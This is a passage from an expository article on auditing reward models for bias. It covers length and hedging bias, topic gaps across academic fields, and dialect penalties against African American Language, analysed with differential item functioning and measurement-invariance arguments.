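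The method assumes that longer responses are not better on average. In the example, the average scores differ by 1.0 between the two lengths. If long responses are actually better by 0.7, only 0.3 of that is bias, and the long response should still win by 0.2. Calibration removes the full 1.0 because it treats impact as bias.

Pooling responses to different prompts can also hide the effect of length on scores. Longer responses may score higher under every prompt, while prompts that call for long responses have lower constants. These two effects can cancel in the pooled data, so calibration would change little even though best-of-N sampling would still favour long responses.

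Fein and colleagues instead adjust the reward model's internal state, a list of numbers h. They subtract the average state for concise answers from the average for verbose ones, scale the result to length 1, and call this direction p. They then remove it:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

In tests on general chat prompts, this reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04, a better result than Huang and colleagues' calibration. On school mathematics, the accuracy of best-of-64 sampling rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. A similar adjustment reduced the penalty for hedging, but the method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing useful agreement or causing other problems.

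The researchers also checked that the length adjustment did not lower accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by more than 5 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, well within that margin. However, 5 points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so a reward model could lose several places and still pass this test.

### When adjustment removes real quality

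Detail and clear layout can help readers, so style's effect on scores may be partly justified. LMSYS warns that its analysis can't rule out a link between length and quality. For example, an answer that includes reasoning is longer and may also be more accurate. Arena gives a similar warning about positive tone.

An auditor could separate useful length from padding by making two longer versions of each response, one that repeats its points in more words and one that adds information raters judge useful. Suppose both are 100 words longer than the original, and the reward model scores the padded version 0.2 higher and the informative version 0.9 higher. The 0.2 is bias, because padding doesn't improve an answer. Subtracting it from both scores would leave the informative version 0.7 ahead of the original. An adjustment based on the average effect of length would instead subtract 0.55, removing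 much of the reward for useful detail.

Even a successful adjustment to the scores can have side effects in training. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a small chatbot with GRPO and a penalty for each token in its responses. The responses became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, changes that an auditor checking only length would have missed. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

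Length bias can also favour short responses. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) compares four strengths of length correction when training a model to solve competition mathematics problems. Without correction, responses became 35.2% shorter. With the strongest correction, they became 33.6% longer, and the model's score on the AIME 2026 contest rose from 21.2% before training to 29.2%. The experiment can't show whether the extra length caused the improvement, but a rule that always penalised longer responses would have discouraged these answers.

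### Scientific fields

Topic is even harder to separate from quality than style is, because changing the topic usually changes the whole response. Dialect gaps can reverse between tasks, so findings from an audit of one topic may not apply to others.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* tested eight reward models on research papers from academic fields including physics, economics and computer science. It used 2,000 titles and abstracts per field from an online archive. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response was the real abstract. Every model showed significant gaps between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields.

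With 2,000 abstracts per field, even a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations is statistically significant. The test statistics imply that field accounts for 3% to 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the reward model. Some of the differences are therefore substantial, but their cause is unclear.

The study treats the abstracts as equally good because experts wrote them all. Experts may all meet a minimum standard, but average quality could still differ between fields. Economists might explain their results more clearly than mathematicians, or the reverse. Abstracts in different fields may also differ in length and in their use of formulas, and the study did not control for either. The prompts differ too, so prompt constants could produce gaps between fields.

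If real quality explained all the gaps between fields, the reward models should broadly agree on which fields score higher. Five of them ordered the fields much as Nemotron-4 340B did, with correlations above 0.8, but one had a correlation of −0.74, which is some evidence that quality isn't the whole explanation.

The study also concludes that the best reward models are the fairest. It measures fairness as the largest gap between fields divided by the overall average score, but that average depends on the zero point of the scale. If the highest and lowest fields average 3 and 2 and the overall average is 2.5, the measure is 40%. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 8% without changing any gap or the Bradley-Terry loss. Nemotron, the top-ranked model on RewardBench, had the second-largest differences between fields when measured by the share of score variation that field explains, at 16%.

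### Separating topic bias from quality

A better test would use one prompt that people can answer with examples from several fields, such as a request to explain exponential decay. One answer could describe radioactive atoms, another a drug leaving the bloodstream, and a third a machine losing value. The auditor would give all three the same length, structure and number of formulas, and have raters who know the subjects check that they are equally clear and correct. To produce equally weak versions, the auditor would add the same mistake to each, such as confusing a constant percentage with a constant amount.

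The scores might look like this.

| Answer | Physics | Medicine | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| With the mistake | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Here the reward model scores both medical answers 0.4 points too low, which is uniform DIF. It scores the correct economics answer accurately but the incorrect one 0.8 points too high, which is non-uniform DIF. Real tests would need many such prompts, because a single example might be unusually familiar or interesting.

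To measure the effect of the prompt, the auditor could then score each answer after a prompt that asks for an example from its field. Suppose the correct medical answer now scores 1.0 below the physics answer. The answers account for 0.4 of that gap, and naming the field in the prompt accounts for the remaining 0.6.

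## What a passed or failed test shows

A test for differential item functioning (DIF) compares a reward model's scores with some measure of quality. If the measure has the same bias as the reward model, the model passes. A model can fail because it responds to something that is part of quality.

### Why a panel can't detect a bias it shares

Suppose several raters score each response. Let θ_n be the quality of response n, and let g_n be 1 if the response is in AAL and 0 if it is in SAE. If every rater treats AAL as a drop of c in quality, rater j's score is

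r_nj = λ_j · (θ_n − c · g_n) − α_j + ε_nj

Now define a new quality, θ′_n = θ_n − c · g_n, and substitute it:

r_nj = λ_j · θ′_n − α_j + ε_nj

The second equation has no penalty, but it predicts exactly the same scores because it lowers the quality of every AAL response by c. Collecting more scores from the same raters won't show which equation is right, since both will fit them equally well. The substitution can also hide non-uniform DIF. If every rater responds only 0.8 times as strongly to quality in AAL, the new quality for AAL responses is 0.8 · θ_n − c, and AAL responses appear to vary less in quality.

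The penalties must be equal in units of quality rather than in points. Suppose raters A and B both take one point off AAL responses, but a unit of quality adds one point to A's scores and two to B's. The penalty is then worth one unit of quality for A and half a unit for B. A test can detect this half-unit difference from their scores, but not how much of it comes from A's harshness or B's leniency.

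Real panels can be strongly biased in one direction. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 LLMs judge whether 15 short self-introductions sounded professional, each in an SAE and an AAL version. All 19 rated the AAL versions professional less often, by 77 percentage points on average and by 14.5 points for the LLM with the smallest gap. Without the pairs, an auditor who took the panel's average as the truth would conclude that this LLM favoured AAL by about 63 points. However, professional tone is only one part of quality, and reward models may agree less than these LLMs did, since Yang's reward models differed even on the direction of the gap.

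Breaking the tie takes evidence from outside the panel, such as matched pairs, known answers or human raters who don't share the penalty. Using two of these methods makes an audit more convincing, because a dialect converter's errors are unrelated to a rater's attitudes.

### When human raters share the bias

The best evidence on how people judge AAL comes from research on offensive language. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on several widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label AAL tweets offensive as other tweets. It also found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in AAL. The words were the same either way, so the labels depended partly on what annotators assumed about the writer.

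*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a study that found a similar pattern in classifiers trained on five collections of labelled tweets. All the classifiers predicted abuse more often in AAL tweets. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with annotators, because tweets in different dialects may also differ in content.

Choosing annotators by race may not solve the problem. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies. In the first, 641 people rated 15 posts, and Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAL posts. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative annotators rated AAL posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. Most of the associations were weak. In the first study, annotators' racist beliefs explained less than 1% of the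 variation in how racist they found AAL posts.

It is unclear whether preference annotators have the same bias, partly because little is known about who annotates most preference datasets, as Mire and colleagues note. If they do, training passes the bias on to the reward model. Suppose annotators treat AAL as half a point worse. When the AAL and SAE versions of a response are equally good, they will choose the SAE version σ(0.5) ≈ 62% of the time. A reward model that copies the penalty predicts 62% and has an average loss of 0.663. A fair reward model predicts 50% and has a loss of 0.693, so training favours the biased one.

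The biased model would also pass an audit based on the same annotators' ratings, even though it scores AAL responses half a point too low at every level of true quality. The fair model would fail because it would appear to favour AAL. Measuring ranking accuracy within each dialect wouldn't reveal the penalty either.

Agreement between annotators is a poor guide to whether they are fair. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), annotators agreed well on whether a text seemed to come from a native speaker of African American Language (chance-corrected agreement of 0.62) but only slightly on whether it was appropriate (0.19). Their average rating for appropriateness would therefore depend on who took part. High agreement can also mean that the annotators share a prejudice.

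An auditor could adapt Sap et al.'s experiment to preference data by telling a random half of the annotators which responses are in AAL. If the two halves rated the responses differently, that would show that assumptions about dialect affect ratings, but not which half rated correctly.

### Passing one test and failing another

A model may treat one sign of a person's identity fairly and another unfairly. All 19 LLMs that Törnberg tested rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 percentage points. When the texts differed in dialect instead, all 19 rated the AAL writer as less hireable, by an average of 31 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that is easiest to notice. An audit that used only names would miss the dialect gap.

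Equal treatment in a chatbot's replies can also hide unequal rewards in its training. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, studied ten series of openly released models, comparing versions from before and after each stage of training. By the end, the models mostly answered in standard English whatever variety the user wrote in. The researchers then measured how direct preference optimization (DPO) changed the probability of two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English:

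matching bonus = [r(x_v, y_v) − r(x_v, y_std)] − [r(x_SAE, y_v) − r(x_SAE, y_std)]

Here r is the change in the reply's log-probability per token, and x_v and y_v are the prompt and reply in variety v. As with paired prompts, any prompt-specific constant cancels. In all ten series, the bonus was higher for British and Australian spelling than for AAL and Singlish after adjustment for reply length and how likely each reply was before DPO.

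The finding is less certain than ten out of ten suggests, because Kou and colleagues chose this analysis after registering their plans, and the registered analysis gave a clear result in only two series. Changing spelling is also different from changing grammar. But Singlish particles are words too, and in seven series their bonus had the opposite sign to the bonus for British spelling.

### Is a penalty for replies in AAL unfair?

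DIF is evidence that a score depends on something besides the property the auditor matched on. Suppose the auditor matches responses on helpfulness, but the reward model's score is

r = λ_1 · helpfulness + λ_2 · suitability for the reader

If AAL replies are less suitable on average, they will score lower than equally helpful SAE replies. This gap is unfair unless the definition of quality includes suitability, in which case it is benign DIF.

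Many AAL speakers prefer chatbots that write in SAE. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three LLMs rewrite a chatbot's side of 100 conversations in light, medium and heavy AAL. Twelve university students who regularly use AAL rated the results. The SAE version did best on all the conversational qualities, with the largest leads in trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role, and heavy AAL did worst.

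The quality of the AAL may explain part of this. The heavy versions had more than three altered spellings per turn, which Finch and colleagues think made them seem exaggerated and offensive. The results also changed when the chatbots spoke aloud, though only eight students rated the spoken versions. A chatbot using SAE wording in an African American voice scored higher on every quality than one with a standard American voice, and adding light AAL improved its ratings for warmth and similarity to the listener.

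A larger study also found a preference for SAE in text. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) asked 498 AAL speakers difficult questions about short videos, such as what colour a woman's watch was. Participants could accept or ignore suggestions from an assistant that wrote in SAE or AAL. They accepted the SAE assistant's suggestions more often, trusted it more and found it less frustrating.

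The preference extends beyond AAL. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six dialects compared replies with more and fewer dialect features. They preferred the reply with fewer features in 53% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the dialect, and the one with more in at most 8%. Some thought features natural for a user were out of place in an assistant's reply.

These results support letting rewards follow the stated preferences of AAL speakers, who are the people most affected. Forcing equal scores would ignore those preferences. The reply is for the user, and a chatbot that uses AAL without being asked may seem to be mocking people who speak it.

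There are also strong reasons to want equal scores. Some users want AAL even though the average preference is for SAE, and a fixed penalty on AAL works against them even when they ask for it. The average preference may also change as models write better AAL or people get used to it. Finch and colleagues suggest that it partly reflects SAE's long dominance in technology. The same reward model might also be used to filter training data, where a penalty meant for chatbot replies would discard good writing by AAL speakers.

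Equal scores wouldn't push a chatbot towards AAL, because reinforcement learning doesn't reward one version of a reply over another when both score the same. A separate setting can then decide which version to use. That fits the findings of *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 104 Black Americans. They generally wanted a choice of variety, favouring SAE in formal settings such as email and being more open to AAL in casual ones. Scoring helpfulness and correctness equally, and handling the choice of variety separately, would meet most of the concerns on both sides.

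Preference training can take the user's dialect into account. Kou and colleagues created training pairs that reward a model for using about as much dialect as the user does and penalise it for using dialect with SAE speakers. A small model trained on these pairs matched users' level of dialect more closely, even on dialect features absent from the pairs, with no detectable increase in dialect for SAE speakers. A model trained on pairs that always rewarded dialect achieved a similar gain only by using more dialect than the user did and adding it to replies for SAE speakers. Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers to decide whether a model should use their dialect.

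An auditor can check whether a penalty plausibly reflects speakers' wishes by adding an explicit request for AAL to the prompt. If the reward model still penalises the AAL reply by the same amount, it isn't following the user's preference. The auditor can also compare how often the reward model and AAL speakers choose the SAE version of the same pairs. If the speakers choose it 60% of the time and the model 85%, the speakers' preference can't justify the whole penalty.

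### Equal measurement and equal prediction

Two reasonable ideas of fairness conflict when groups differ in average quality. One is equal measurement, which means that equally good responses have the same distribution of scores across groups. The other is equal prediction, which means that responses with the same score are equally good on average, whichever group they come from. The psychometrician Roger Millsap proved in 1997 that the two are incompatible except in unusual cases (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008, *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*).

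Suppose chatbots write better in English than in another language. Quality averages 0.5 in English and −0.5 in the other language, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A response is good if its quality is above 0. The reward model measures quality the same way in both languages, so its score is always quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A filter accepts responses that score above 0.

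Half of the variation in scores within each language is error, so a response that scores 0 has an expected quality halfway between 0 and its language's average. This expected quality is 0.25 in English and −0.25 in the other language. For the same score to predict the same quality in both languages, the reward model would have to score every response in the other language a full point lower.

| | English | Other language | Other language, one point off |
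|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality at a score of 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Good responses accepted | 79% | 71% | 37% |
| Accepted responses that are good | 86% | 61% | 79% |

The first two columns show that equal measurement doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Good responses in the other language are more likely to be rejected because more of them are barely good enough, and a small error can push those below the threshold. An auditor can't conclude from this gap in rejections that the reward model is biased.

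*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects an error in the 2008 paper's result for groups with unequal spreads. It also shows that the conflict doesn't depend on linear scores and arises for many distributions besides the normal, as long as better responses are more likely to be accepted. Heesen and Romeijn compare the conflict to the well-known machine learning result that a classifier with equal error rates in two groups will have unequal predictive value if one group has a higher share of true cases.

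Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts prefer equal measurement to equal prediction. Under equal prediction, an intelligence test could count as unbiased even if equally intelligent people got different scores because of their ethnicity. Prediction also depends on which outcome the tester chooses and when they measure it. The same argument applies to reward models, because the one-point penalty rejects most of the good responses in the other language for faults in other responses. However, a developer mainly concerned with how many bad responses pass a safety filter might reasonably care more about prediction.

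Reducing error makes the conflict smaller. The penalty needed for equal prediction is

gap in average quality × (1 − reliability) / reliability

The penalty is 1 point when reliability is 0.5, as in the example, but only 0.11 points when it is 0.9. The conflict also disappears in an audit with well-made matched pairs, but it returns when the reward model scores ordinary responses that differ in quality between groups.

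### Does "quality" mean the same thing for people and models?

All these methods assume that quality is a property that can be measured. Some researchers object to using tests designed for people on AI at all. In a 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse.

There is good evidence for the objection when the AI system takes the test. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that LLMs often agreed with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. Their answers also didn't show the five separate traits that the test finds in people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 LLMs questionnaires on sexism, racism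 and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in tasks such as writing reference letters, and some correlated negatively with it.

An audit of a reward model treats the model as the measuring instrument, not the thing being measured, so it doesn't assume that the model has a personality or any other human trait. For example, a solution to an equation is right or wrong whether or not the reward model understands it as a person would.

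The objection is stronger when quality combines several properties. Suppose the AAL responses are 0.4 points more correct than the SAE ones but 0.4 points less warm. If people weight correctness at 0.5 and warmth at 1, they will rate the AAL responses 0.2 points lower overall. A reward model with the opposite weights will score them 0.2 points higher. An audit that matched responses on people's overall ratings would report a bias towards AAL, even though the reward model ignores dialect and gives correctness more weight than people do.

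Psychometricians would test this. The auditor can have people and reward models score the same responses on several criteria, then check whether one hidden property explains each set of scores and whether the slopes agree between the sets. This tests measurement invariance with the type of rater as the group. If one property isn't enough, the auditor should match responses on correctness and warmth separately, which would remove the false bias in the example. If the reward model gives only one overall score, the auditor can't run this check and has to decide what counts as quality before testing.

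Suppose a reward model scores the African American Language version of a correct answer half a point below the Standard American English version, and a filter then rejects the lower-scored version. Both facts are true under any definition of quality, but deciding whether the lower score was deserved requires choosing one.
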